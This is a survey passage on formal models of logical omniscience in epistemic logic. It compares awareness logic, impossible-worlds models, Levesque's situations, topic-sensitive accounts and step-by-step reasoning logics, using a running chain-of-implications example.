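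A belief base can also contain sentences about other agents' bases. In Lorini's example, agent 1 has stored p and "agent 2 explicitly believes p", while agent 2 has stored only p. Both agents take for granted that p implies q, so the model includes only states where this holds. Agent 1 implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes q, although neither has stored q. At every state accessible to agent 1, agent 2's base contains p, so agent 2 can access only states where p, and therefore q, is true.

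*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) uses the belief base where Halpern and Moses gave each processor an abstract "view". In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song (2022) also compute awareness from the belief base.

Lorini proves that a formula of his logic can be true in one of his models exactly when its translation into awareness logic can be true in an awareness model. His advance is therefore in how modellers build the models. A robot's designer can write down the sentences in its memory, and the definitions then determine which states the robot considers possible.

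### Equal expressive power and its limits

Halpern and Pucella compare stored lists, awareness and algorithmic knowledge with a fourth approach, in which an agent may consider logically impossible worlds possible. They begin with the known theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences.

To specify exactly which sentences an agent knows, a modeller using a list or an algorithm writes those sentences into it. A modeller using awareness puts them in the agent's awareness set and has the agent consider no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all accessible worlds, so the agent knows exactly the sentences in its awareness set. A modeller using impossible worlds gives the agent a single accessible world where only the chosen sentences are true.

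The equivalence fails if the agent must consider at least one logically possible world. Under awareness logic it then cannot know both p and "not p", but a list can still contain both. Awareness models also differ from impossible-worlds models because awareness sets can vary between worlds. An agent may be aware of φ at every world it considers possible, yet at the actual world be aware of "the agent knows φ" but not of φ. It can then know that it knows φ without knowing φ. This cannot happen in the corresponding models with impossible worlds. If "the agent knows φ" is true at a possible world the agent considers possible, φ is true at every world it considers possible, so it knows φ. This difference disappears if knowledge must also be factive.

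Adding probability makes the difference larger. A probabilistic model distributes probability over the worlds the agent considers possible, so there must be at least one such world. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. In awareness logic those worlds obey logic, so equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1. Limiting the agent's awareness can prevent it from knowing these facts, but doesn't change the probabilities.

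Someone who has not factored 8051 may think it equally likely to be prime or composite. If arithmetic holds in all worlds, the awareness model assigns probability 0 to "8051 is prime". A model with impossible worlds can instead place half the probability on worlds where 8051 is prime. In such a model, the probabilities of φ and "not φ" can also add up to more than 1, if both are true in some worlds, or less than 1, if neither is true in some worlds. Halpern and Pucella consider the awareness model's probabilities correct if they represent objective chances, but too restrictive if they represent the agent's own estimates.

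### Whether a list can explain ignorance

The main objection to all these approaches is that listing the sentences an agent knows neither explains nor predicts the agent's ignorance. Leaving r off the list only records that the agent does not know r. If any set of sentences can be the set an agent knows, the general theory rules nothing out. An agent could know "p and q" without knowing "q and p". Parikh (2008), in *Sentences, Belief and Logical Omniscience, or What Does Deduction Tell Us?*, complains more broadly that most models of belief do not try to explain what believing something consists in.

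Halpern and Pucella accept the objection to bare lists, which they say do not help anyone discover the properties of knowledge in a given situation. Pucella also concedes that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting general laws. The reply is that each application supplies its own constraint. Pucella shows that once a theorist fixes an agent's deductive system, she can mechanically derive from its rules a complete set of axioms for the agent's explicit knowledge. For example, a system that includes modus ponens yields deductive closure as an axiom. An analyst can then explain the eavesdropper's ignorance by checking that no derivation leads from the intercepted messages to the secret. This reply is convincing for a machine whose program an engineer can read, but less so for people, because no one has a full list of the rules they use.

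Halpern and Pucella advise choosing a model according to why the agent is ignorant. Awareness based on atoms suits an agent that lacks a concept, such as someone who cannot imagine one of the possible outcomes of a war. Algorithmic knowledge suits an agent with limited computing power if the modeller knows which algorithm it uses, but often she does not. For example, Alice may wonder whether Eve has decrypted a message without knowing how Eve would do it. Alice can use an awareness model with some worlds where Eve is aware of the contents and others where she is not, and assign a probability to each group. Because the awareness set can be arbitrary, Alice can represent Eve's success or failure without guessing at her method.

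None of these models fits an agent who treats a logically settled question as open. Suppose that n is a large prime and Alice does not know whether it is prime. She understands the question and has no particular algorithm in mind. An awareness model can describe her with a single world where n is prime and an awareness set that omits the sentence "n is prime". It correctly implies that she does not know that n is prime, but it misrepresents why, because she has considered the sentence and thinks it might be false. To represent that, a model needs a logically impossible world where n is composite.

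## Models that include logically impossible worlds

Hintikka proposed adding such worlds in 1975. Jago reconstructs his reasoning as a choice among four claims that cannot all be true:

- An agent knows φ if and only if φ is true at every world that its information leaves open.
- Some agents know φ without knowing everything that φ implies.
- A sentence is a logical truth if and only if it is true at every possible world.
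- Every world that an agent's information leaves open is logically possible.

One could deny the second claim by arguing that the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, so deduction never provides new information. Jago answers that mathematicians surely learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hintikka gave up the fourth claim. He argued that people who do not work out every consequence of what they know have to consider options that look possible but contain hidden contradictions.

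The truth clause for K then ranges over more worlds:

Kφ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world, possible or impossible, that is accessible from w.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* defines an impossible world, in one of its definitions, as a world where the laws of logic fail. In the simplest models, the modeller lists the sentences that are true at such a world instead of working out the truth of complex sentences from their parts. Logical truth is still defined as truth at every possible world, so the agent's limits do not affect the modeller's logic.

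In the chain example, suppose that the three premises are true at every accessible world. The model can now represent an agent that has inferred q but not r, which the standard model could not:

| What the agent has inferred | Truth values of q and r at the accessible worlds |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | both true; q true and r false; both false |
| q | both true; q true and r false |
| q and r | both true |

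Only the world where q and r are both true is logically possible. Each inference rules out an impossible world, just as looking out of the window rules out the worlds with different weather. The main attraction of the approach is that it treats deduction and observation in the same way.

### Urns that change between draws

Hintikka wanted to allow only impossible worlds whose inconsistency is too subtle for a competent everyday reasoner to notice, and he used Veikko Rantala's urn models to construct them. These models treat a sentence containing "every" or "some" as a game in which two players draw objects from an urn, one trying to make the sentence true and the other trying to make it false. The contents of the urn stay the same throughout the game in an ordinary world, but in an impossible world some objects may be missing at later draws.

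Suppose an urn holds a red ball and a blue ball, but only the blue one is available at the second draw. "There is a red ball" is true and takes one draw to check. "For every ball, there is a red ball" takes two draws. The two sentences are logically equivalent as long as the urn is not empty, but here the second is false because no red ball is available at the second draw. An agent who considers this world possible can know the first sentence without knowing the second.

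A sentence's depth is the number of nested quantifiers in it, and this determines how many draws a player needs. If an urn changes only after draw d, every sentence of depth d or less has the truth value it would have in an ordinary world. Hintikka argued that someone who understands a sentence of depth d has to consider sequences of d draws, but that she is not logically required to consider longer ones. This gives a principled reason why she might miss a consequence of greater depth.

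Urn models do not help with the chain example, however, because p, q and r contain no quantifiers. Evaluating them involves no draws from the urn, and "not" and "implies" behave as usual. The agent still knows r as soon as it hears the third premise, and it would know the conclusion of a thousand-link chain just as quickly.

### Worlds where anything can be true

A modeller can avoid all closure by including a world for every set of sentences, even contradictory ones. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, point out that this also removes all logical competence. For any two different sentences, some world makes the first true and the second false, so an agent may know "it is raining and it is cold" without knowing "it is raining". The general theory then puts no more limits on what an agent can know than a model that just lists the agent's stored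 sentences.

The modeller could stipulate that φ is true at every world where φ ∧ ψ is true. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, object that this merely restates the desired result. The stipulation gives the right answer about conjunctions but does not explain why knowing a conjunction should include knowing its parts.

### Levesque's situations

A more orderly option is to let worlds break classical logic while obeying a weaker one. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, did this for belief, hoping to give knowledge-representation systems a better foundation than Hintikka's models. He replaced worlds with situations, which may support the truth of an atom, its falsity, both or neither. The rules for longer sentences are:

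- A situation supports the truth of ¬φ if it supports the falsity of φ, and supports the falsity of ¬φ if it supports the truth of φ.
- It supports the truth of φ ∨ ψ if it supports the truth of at least one of them, and the falsity of φ ∨ ψ if it supports the falsity of both.
- It supports the truth of φ ∧ ψ if it supports the truth of both, and the falsity of φ ∧ ψ if it supports the falsity of at least one.

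"φ implies ψ" abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. An agent explicitly believes φ if and only if every situation it considers supports the truth of φ. Implicit belief has its own operator and remains closed under classical logic.

A situation can support both p and ¬p while supporting neither q nor ¬q. Because it supports ¬p, it also supports ¬p ∨ q, which is "p implies q". An agent that considers such a situation can therefore believe p and "p implies q" without believing q, and the agent in the chain example need not believe r.

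An agent's explicit beliefs are still closed under many inferences. If it explicitly believes φ ∧ ψ, it believes each of φ and ψ, and if it believes φ, it believes ¬¬φ and φ ∨ ψ. In general, its explicit beliefs are closed under entailment in a relevance logic, a kind of logic in which premises entail a conclusion only if they share some subject matter with it. Someone who believes only that it is raining need not believe "it is snowing or it is not snowing", because a situation may assign no truth value to "it is snowing".

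Checking this kind of entailment is fast for sentences in conjunctive normal form. Such a sentence is a conjunction of clauses, and each clause is a disjunction of atoms and negated atoms. One such sentence entails another if and only if every clause of the second contains all the members of some clause of the first. A program can compare each clause of the first with each clause of the second, so the running time grows roughly with the product of the sentences' lengths.

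To see why the test works, suppose a clause C in the conclusion contains no premise clause in full. Take the situation that supports every atom and negated atom except the members of C. Every premise clause has a member outside C, so the situation supports all the premises but not C.

The premises of the chain example have the clauses {p}, {¬p, q} and {¬q, r}. None of them is a subset of {r}, so the agent need not believe r. The clause {p} is a subset of {p, s}, so the agent must believe "p or s", where s could be "it is snowing". It must also believe the odd sentence "q, or both p and not p", whose clauses are {q, p} and {q, ¬p}. No fast test is known for sentences in other forms, and rewriting them in conjunctive normal form can make them exponentially longer.

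Levesque's agent believes many useless disjunctions but misses r, the one conclusion that a person would draw. The model's explanation for this is also strange, because someone who was interrupted before inferring q was not wondering whether p might be both true and false. Bjerring and Skipper add that not all limited reasoners use a weaker logic. For example, a program that generates classical proofs uses every classical rule but runs out of time. Even a reasoner who used Levesque's logic could not draw all of its consequences.

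### Bjerring's impossibility result

Theorists would like to model an agent between these extremes, one that misses remote consequences but not obvious ones. David Lewis told the logician Graham Priest in a letter that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but did not understand what separates them from blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* showed in 2013 that one natural class of models allows no such distinction.

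He calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of an elementary inference rule yields some φ together with ¬φ. Other inconsistent sets are subtly inconsistent. For example, p, "p implies q" and "not q" are blatantly inconsistent, because one use of modus ponens gives q. The set containing p, "p implies q", "q implies r" and "not r" is subtly inconsistent, because reaching a contradiction takes two steps. A world is blatantly impossible if the sentences true there include a blatant inconsistency. Bjerring proved that no collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

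- At least one world is impossible.
- Every world is complete: for each sentence, either it or its negation is true there.
- No world is blatantly impossible.

Suppose the agent in the chain example knows the three premises but not r. By the truth clause, r is not true at some accessible world where the premises are all true, and since that world is complete, "not r" is true there. Completeness also requires either q or "not q" to be true there. If q is true, then q, "q implies r" and "not r" are all true. If "not q" is true, then p, "p implies q" and "not q" are all true. Either way, a single application of modus ponens fails there, so the world is not just subtly inconsistent.

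An impossible world where the first sentence in a chain of implications is true and the last is false violates modus ponens, however long the chain is. Even in a chain with a thousand links, a true sentence must come just before a false one somewhere, and modus ponens fails at that link.

The general proof shows that every complete world free of three small faults is logically possible. Bjerring takes "not" and "implies" as basic and defines the other connectives from them. The faults are:

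- φ and ¬φ are both true.
- φ, φ → ψ and ¬ψ are all true.
- ¬(φ → ψ) is true together with ¬φ or with ψ.

If a complete world has none of these faults, some ordinary assignment of truth values makes every sentence of the world true, so the world is possible. This assignment gives "true" to exactly the atoms that are true at the world, and the values of longer sentences follow by the ordinary rules. These values match the world for sentences of every length. Negations match because exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true at the world. Implications match because the other two faults are absent. Without the second fault, whenever φ → ψ is true at the world, φ is not true there or ψ is, as the ordinary rule requires. Without the third, whenever φ → ψ is not true there, φ is true and ψ is not. Every impossible complete world must therefore contain at least one of the faults, and each fault takes at most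 one step to expose.

Banning blatantly impossible worlds therefore bans all impossible worlds, which makes the agent logically omniscient again. If the model admits blatantly impossible worlds, the agent fails to rule out something it could refute in one step. The result does not depend on the exact rules, because all three faults show up within a few steps in most standard proof systems.

Bjerring proved this result only for propositional logic, though he expects similar results for stronger logics. An example from arithmetic suggests why. In a complete world where 8051 is prime, it must be false that 83 × 97 = 8051. Then either at least one of the simpler facts 83 × 100 = 8300, 83 × 3 = 249 and 8300 − 249 = 8051 is also false there, or all three are true but what follows from them is not.

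Bjerring's definition measures the length of a refutation, not the work of finding it. Someone who examines a thousand-link chain from the beginning may check 999 sound links before she reaches the broken one. She may therefore not be able to rule such a world out "easily", even though one step is enough once she knows where to look.

The proof does not cover partial worlds, which leave some sentences neither true nor false, and Bjerring does not settle whether they can help. A partial world could make the three premises of the chain example true and leave q and r undecided. A single inference step can then produce q but not a contradiction. If an agent must reject any world that leaves undecided what the agent can easily infer, it must reject this one, and Bjerring suspects that the original problem then returns. If the agent does not have to reject such worlds, they could leave even "p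 implies p" undecided, and the agent would fail to know the most obvious truths.

Bjerring and Skipper give a shorter argument that does not assume complete worlds. Suppose that when some sentences are true at an accessible world, everything that follows from them by a trivial step is true there too. In the chain example, q is then true at every accessible world, and so r is too. Any conclusion with a proof made of trivial steps follows in the same way, however long the proof. The argument also works without worlds, because an agent that knows every trivial consequence of what it knows is omniscient. Bjerring and Skipper therefore try to explain an agent's competence by the inferences it can make next.

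### No definite point of failure

In later work, Jago replies that "trivial" has no sharp boundary. Some inferences are clearly trivial and others clearly are not, but for many there is no fact of the matter. Hawke and colleagues describe his model as ranking worlds by logical plausibility, which separates blatant impossibilities, such as 2 + 2 = 5, from subtle ones, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

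Someone may know the first sentence of a thousand-link chain of implications, and every link in it, but not the last sentence. She must have missed a trivial step somewhere, but on Jago's view it is indeterminate which one, much as on a familiar treatment of baldness no particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. Her knowledge is therefore not closed under trivial inference, though no single trivial inference is a determinate exception. This explains why it sounds wrong to say of a competent person that she knows q and "q implies r" but does not know r, even though she is not omniscient.

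This is plausible for a person whose attention fades during a long argument. It is less plausible for a short chain of inferences or for a program whose memory we can read. If the program in the chain example stores q and then stops, an engineer can see exactly which inference it did not make.

### Limiting closure by subject matter

Hawke and colleagues use only logically possible worlds and explain ignorance in other ways. They ask what else any agent must know if it knows something, whatever its computing power. Someone who knows that Jones is horrendously late already knows that Jones is late, without having to infer it. On their account, the second claim is part of the content of the first because it is true wherever the first is true and adds no new subject matter.

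What a sentence is about is its topic. "Not" does not change a sentence's topic, and φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ both have the combined topics of φ and ψ. Hawke and colleagues also divide an agent's knowledge into frames of mind, each with its own topic and its own set of worlds that it leaves open:

An agent knows φ in a frame of mind if and only if the topic of φ is part of the frame's topic and φ is true at every world that the frame leaves open.

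The agent knows φ if it knows φ in at least one frame.

Topics account for an example of Stalnaker's. King William III of England may have known that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but he did not know this because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. Frames account for people who fail to combine facts they know. Jones knows that Mary lives in New York, that Fred lives in Boston, and which of the two cities is further north. If he keeps these facts in separate frames, he may not realise that Mary must travel north to visit Fred.

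Merging frames does not always produce the missing conclusion. In another example, Mary knows in one frame that her tax return contains no mistakes, because she has checked it carefully. In a different frame, she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake. When she considers both facts together, she reasonably stops trusting her own check. She no longer knows that her return is correct, and she does not learn that the accountant is wrong, although he is.

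Within a single frame, closure differs from the closure that Levesque's situations allow:

| If the agent knows or believes | must it know or believe | Arbitrary impossible worlds | Levesque's situations | Topics, within one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | φ | no | yes | yes |
| φ | φ ∨ ψ | no | yes | only if the frame covers the topic of ψ |
| φ and φ → ψ | ψ | no | no | yes |

The topic account avoids Levesque's useless disjunctions about unfamiliar subjects, but it restores deductive closure. An agent that holds the three premises of the chain example in one frame of mind knows r at once, and the same is true however long the chain is. The account also implies that anyone who knows p also knows p preceded by a thousand negations. Hawke and colleagues answer, following Stalnaker, that someone who hesitates over that sentence knows the fact it expresses but doesn't know what the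 sentence means.

They concede that this answer does not cover mathematics. "8051 is composite" is true at every possible world and has the same topic as "8051 is composite or it is not", so the answer implies that anyone who knows the second sentence also knows the first, without doing any division. As one repair, they consider admitting mathematically impossible situations where 8051 is prime. They are more reluctant to admit logically impossible ones, because they fear this would lead to a world for every set of sentences.

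Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, raise a related problem. Every trefoil knot is chiral, which means that no combination of turning and sliding makes it match its mirror image. Someone may know that a shape is a trefoil knot without knowing that it is chiral, and a topic account can allow this if she has not grasped the topic of chirality. Suppose she knows the weaker claim "this shape is a trefoil knot or it is chiral". That claim already covers the topic of chirality, and the shape is chiral at every possible world where the claim is true. The account therefore implies that she knows the shape is chiral, but finding this out would normally take mathematics, an expert's word or a demanding exercise in mental rotation. They direct the argument mainly at a later account by Berto and Hawke, but they argue that it also applies to the other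 topic accounts, and that a version of it still holds when impossible worlds are added.

### Ignorance of what one understands

The same difficulty arises for ignorance. It needs separate treatment because ignorance may be more than a lack of knowledge. Someone who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3 does not know that 1 + 1 = 3, but many philosophers would not call her ignorant of it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, examine three kinds of ignorance that logicians had already formalised with possible worlds:

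- An agent is ignorant whether φ if φ is true at one accessible world and false at another.
- A truth φ is unknown to the agent if φ is false at some accessible world.
- An agent is disbelievingly ignorant of a truth φ if φ is false at every accessible world other than the actual one, as when she thinks that her brother is in Rome and he is not.

Under all three definitions, an agent who is ignorant of a sentence is ignorant of every logically equivalent sentence. Under the first, a logical truth is not false at any accessible world, so no agent is ignorant of whether it holds, and logical omniscience returns in another form.

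Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt the example of William III. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". The sentence p is logically equivalent to "p, and either q or not q". William was not ignorant of p, but he was ignorant of the longer sentence, because he could not even begin to reason about nuclear war. Their new clause for the first kind of ignorance therefore gives two ways of being ignorant:

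An agent is ignorant whether φ if and only if it does not grasp the topic of φ, or φ is true at one accessible world and false at another.

The clause gives the right answer about William, but it does not help with an agent who understands the question, because she can be ignorant only in the second way. If the rules of arithmetic hold at every accessible world, an agent who understands what prime numbers are and which number 8051 is must know whether 8051 is prime, even if she has not yet tried to divide it by anything.

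## Knowledge that grows by steps of reasoning

Someone who starts dividing 8051 by the primes in order will know its factors in a few minutes. Most of the models so far describe what an agent knows at one moment and leave out the reasoning that takes it to the next. On a different view, agents achieve deductive closure over time by reasoning, so a model of a limited agent has to count steps of reasoning or measure effort in some other way.

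Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, gives the reason for this view as two requirements on any model of an agent with bounded resources:

- Non-closure: the agent's knowledge is not closed under any logical law, except the trivial one that takes φ to φ.
- Non-ignorance: if the agent knows the premises of a valid inference and knows the rule, then it can infer the conclusion, given sufficient resources.

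Models of a single moment have trouble representing an agent who is neither logically omniscient nor logically ignorant, as in the impossible-worlds approach. The conflict disappears once the requirement that the agent not be ignorant applies to what it can come to know next. For example, an agent may know p and "p implies q" without knowing q, but be able to infer q in one step.

### Beliefs at each tick of a clock

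The computer scientists Jennifer Drapkin and Donald Perlis proposed a logic of this kind in the 1980s. In *Step-Logics*, they complained that earlier models of limited reasoning, including Konolige's and Levesque's, reduced the set of conclusions but still let the agent draw them all at once. In one of their examples, a planner must save a woman called Nell from an approaching train. It may fail by working out a plan too slowly, or even by taking too long to deduce that phoning the train depot will take too long. In another example, two agents must find out whether C is true. Each deduces that the other can derive C, assumes that the other has already done so, and stops work, so neither derives C although both could.

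Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, worked the idea out as step logic. The agent has no beliefs at tick 0. At every later tick, it applies each of its rules once, wherever the rule fits, to the beliefs it held at the previous tick. In their main example the rules have these effects:

- The agent reads the time from a clock and adopts any new observations as beliefs.
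- It applies modus ponens, both to plain sentences and to generalisations.
- If a sentence occurs inside one of its beliefs but it did not believe that sentence at the previous tick, it concludes that it did not know the sentence then.
- It records any direct contradiction between two beliefs.
- It keeps its other beliefs, but drops the old time and any two sentences it has recorded as contradictory.

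Suppose the agent in the chain example hears its three premises at tick 1. The table leaves out more complicated conclusions about the agent's ignorance, such as that it had not known that it knew q.

| Tick | Beliefs about p, q and r | New conclusions about its ignorance of q and r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | p, p → q, q → r | none |
| 2 | the premises and q | it did not know q or r at tick 1 |
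| 3 | the premises, q and r | it did not know r at tick 2 |
| 4 | the premises, q and r | none |

At tick 2 the agent has inferred q but not r, a state that the standard model lacks. If the chain has a thousand links, the agent believes the last sentence at tick 1001. Its knowledge of its own ignorance is always one tick old, because it can examine a set of beliefs only when that set is complete.

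An observer can use a separate theory to predict the agent's beliefs. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call such a theory analytically complete if, for every tick and every sentence, it proves either that the agent believes the sentence at that tick or that it does not. They proved that their observer's theory is analytically complete for a very simple agent that deduces only tautologies. A logic of implicit knowledge cannot predict what an agent believes at each tick.

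Timing also matters when agents reason about one another. In the three-wise-men problem, a close relative of the muddy-children puzzle, each man works out the colour of the spot on his own forehead from the others' failure to answer. He can learn from their silence only if they have had long enough to think. *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* therefore models the puzzle with agents that reason step by step. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* argues more generally that planning is itself an action and that an agent should recognise it as one. The researchers later renamed the approach, and Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues present it under its new name in *Active Logics*.

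### Operators for reasoning

Step logic represents knowledge as a changing list of sentences. Ho Ngoc Duc instead added an operator to ordinary epistemic logic. In his logic, as Rasmussen describes it, ⟨F⟩φ means that φ is true after some course of reasoning by the agent. One axiom takes the place of deductive closure:

(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → ⟨F⟩Kψ

An agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ can come to know ψ, but need not know it yet. Further axioms let the agent come to know the axioms of propositional logic in the same way. The agent can therefore come to know any given tautology by reasoning, but need not already know it.

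Rasmussen's objection is that Duc's operator treats all reasoning alike. Two steps and two billion steps both count as "some reasoning". The axioms also provide every agent with a complete proof system, so they cannot describe an agent that knows some rules and lacks others. He therefore gives each rule its own operator and its own cost, a whole number that represents the time an application takes. If MP stands for modus ponens and μ for its cost, ⟨MP⟩^μ φ means that φ is true after some application of modus ponens at cost μ. In the chain example, his axioms imply

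⟨MP⟩^μ ⟨MP⟩^μ Kr,

so the agent can know r at a total cost of 2μ. For a thousand-link chain, the cost is 1000μ.

In step logic, an agent that can make two unrelated inferences makes both in one tick, while Rasmussen's logic adds a separate cost for each. Step logic also determines which conclusions the agent will draw, whereas Rasmussen's operator only describes conclusions it can draw if it applies the right rule to the right premises.

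Rasmussen's axioms for rules need a restriction. As he states them, they imply that any sentence true before an inference remains true after it, including "the agent does not know q". When the agent in the chain example infers q, the axioms imply that it then both knows q and does not know q, which no later state could satisfy. This contradiction is avoided if only facts about the world and about what the agent already knows carry over.

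Rasmussen gave axioms without models. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) supplied two kinds of model. One represents a reasoning step as a move from one world to another, and the other uses impossible worlds. Bjerring and Skipper (the same Rasmussen, under a shorter name) also used impossible worlds. In their models, a step of reasoning adds its conclusion to what is true at each world the agent considers possible. In the chain example, one step can make q true at all those worlds, and another can then make r true there too. The worlds need not obey any rule in advance, so Bjerring's impossibility result does not undermine these models.

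Solaki's thesis also extends the impossible-worlds version to track the resources that reasoning consumes. In later work with Franz Berto and Sonja Smets, she specified how much of each resource, such as time or memory, a rule uses, and allowed an inference only if the agent has enough capacity left. An agent with capacity for only one use of modus ponens can then learn q but not r.

### Counting nested case splits

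Counting inferences is not the only way to measure effort. Gerhard Lakemeyer and Hector Levesque developed a logic of limited belief that counts how deeply an agent nests its suppositions. Its agent begins with explicit beliefs written as clauses, as in Levesque's fast test, and its beliefs come in levels:

- At level 0, the agent believes what it can get from its clauses by unit propagation: when it has ruled out every member of a clause but one, it accepts the remaining member. It also believes any clause that contains a clause it already believes.
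- At level k + 1, it may split on one more atom. It supposes that the atom is true, then that it is false, and believes whatever it reaches at level k in both cases.

The agent in the chain example believes r at level 0. It derives q from p and the clause {¬p, q}, then derives r from q and {¬q, r}. It would also believe the conclusion of a thousand-link chain at level 0, because following the chain never requires a supposition.

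A conclusion at level 1 can have a much shorter proof than one at level 0. Suppose someone tells the agent "if it rains, Ann takes the bus" and "if it does not rain, Ann takes the bus". Unit propagation derives nothing from these two sentences, so the agent has to suppose that it is raining, conclude that Ann takes the bus, and then reach the same conclusion supposing that it is not raining. If the agent instead hears four conditionals, one for each combination of rain or no rain with weekday or weekend, it needs two nested case splits and reaches the conclusion only at level 2.

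The level limits how long the search takes. With n atoms, each split offers a choice of n atoms and two truth values, so a search to level k examines at most (2n)^k combinations, with a quick round of unit propagation for each. For 100 atoms and level 2, that is 40,000 combinations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for a complete check of the truth values. At any fixed level, the running time therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the agent's beliefs. If the level can grow with the problem, deciding what the agent believes at a given level is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The best known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

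With n atoms, level n covers every combination of truth values, so every propositional consequence of the agent's beliefs appears at some level. In *A Tractable, Expressive, and Eventually Complete First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, Lakemeyer and Levesque extended this property, which they call eventual completeness, to sentences with "every" and "some". No program can calculate in advance which level will be enough for these sentences. Such a program could decide whether any first-order sentence follows from any others, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. An agent that has reached level 5 without an answer therefore has no general way to tell whether level 6 would give one.

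### Whether a claim to knowledge comes with a feasible proof

Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test, based on effort, for whether a logic avoids logical omniscience. A logic passes only if, for every theorem stating that the agent knows φ, there is a proof of φ whose size is at most polynomial in the length of that theorem.

Ordinary epistemic logic probably fails the test. If φ is a tautology, Kφ is a theorem only one symbol longer than φ, so the logic passes only if every tautology has a proof at most polynomially longer than itself. Most complexity theorists believe that no proof system has such short proofs for all tautologies, though nobody has proved it.

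Justification logic replaces the K in such claims with a term that records the agent's reason. The formula t : φ means that t is a justification for φ, and the main axiom shows how justifications combine:

s : (φ → ψ) → (t : φ → (s · t) : ψ)

In the chain example, let a, b and c be the agent's reasons for p, "p implies q" and "q implies r". Then b · a is a reason for q, and c · (b · a) is a reason for r. The reason for the last sentence of a thousand-link chain is a term with a thousand uses of "·". When the starting reasons are reasons for logical axioms, the term is a condensed proof, and the number of steps in the full proof grows only in proportion to the term's length. Justification logic therefore passes the test, because a claim that rests on a long proof is itself long.

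An agent that passes the test still reaches its conclusions instantly. As soon as a, b and c are reasons for the three premises, c · (b · a) is a reason for r. The test measures how much reasoning a claim requires, not whether the agent has done it. To represent an agent's limits, a modeller has to add another condition, for example that the agent knows only those sentences for which it has a justification below a certain length.

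### Limits on nesting and on evidence

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits the depth of the sentences an agent can know. A sentence's depth is the largest number of "knows" operators nested inside one another in it. An agent knows φ if and only if φ is true at every world its information leaves open and the agent's depth is at least that of φ. An agent of depth 1 can therefore know r and know that it knows r, but cannot know that it knows that it knows r. In the standard model, an agent that knows r also knows that it knows r, and so on without end.

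Depth is a useful measure for the muddy-children puzzle, where each child reasons about what the others know. Arthaud and Rinard proved that with k muddy children, a muddy child can solve the puzzle only if she has depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she does. These conditions are sufficient if she also knows that another muddy child has depth of at least k − 2, that this child knows a third has depth of at least k − 3, and so on. The sentence "I don't know whether I am muddy" has depth 1, so processing it leaves a child with one less unit of depth for later reasoning.

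It is hard to decide how an announcement should affect a child who is too shallow to follow it. If it uses up depth she does not have, she ends up knowing nothing, not even the simplest tautology, which Arthaud and Rinard call amnesia. A simple repair is to let only children who are deep enough take in the announcement, but then a shallow child can pick up what deeper ones have learned. In the version Arthaud and Rinard prefer, a child who cannot follow an announcement remains unsure whether anyone made it.

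*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the resources an agent needs to obtain evidence. In one example, a robot explores a network, and each path it travels uses battery power. The formula F_a φ means that a budget of a is enough to obtain evidence for φ. Combining evidence may require a larger budget than obtaining either part. If the robot needs 2 units to find evidence for p and 3 units for q, a budget of 5 is enough for "p and q". A hurried agent can also accept a claim because evidence within a small budget supports it and no evidence within the same budget contradicts it, even if a search with a larger budget would show that the claim is false.

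Neither limit slows down deduction. Arthaud and Rinard keep deductive closure as an axiom, and the sentences in the chain example contain no "knows", so an agent of depth 0 knows r at once. Majer and colleagues have a rule that if φ → ψ is provable, any budget that is enough for φ is enough for ψ. They note that logical truths may require resources, and give hard mathematical proofs as an example. But all theorems of their logic are provably equivalent, so a long and difficult tautology requires the same budget as "p or not p".

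### Whether effort has a natural unit

The measures disagree widely about how much harder a long chain is than a short one:

| Measure | Two links | A thousand links |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks in step logic, after hearing the premises | 2 | 1000 |
| Rasmussen's costs for modus ponens | 2μ | 1000μ |
| Applications in a justification term | 2 | 1000 |
| Nested case splits | 0 | 0 |
| Nesting of "knows" | 0 | 0 |

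Even a single measure gives different results when the rules change. Suppose a step-logic agent can also infer "p implies r" directly from "p implies q" and "q implies r". It can then double the length of the longest implication it knows at each tick, so it reaches the end of the thousand-link chain at tick 11 instead of tick 1001. By then it has also stored about half a million implications, most of them useless to it. Because a tick includes every available inference, ticks can measure time only for an agent that can make unlimited inferences in parallel.

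Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis say that an agent should draw only a few conclusions at each tick, and acknowledge that their idealisation does not yet achieve this. When they ran their simplest step logic on an IBM personal computer, so many tautologies accumulated within a few ticks that the program slowed severely. They planned to add a notion of relevance to limit the accumulation. Such a notion would have to select which inferences the agent makes, and that selection is a large part of what distinguishes a good reasoner from a poor one.

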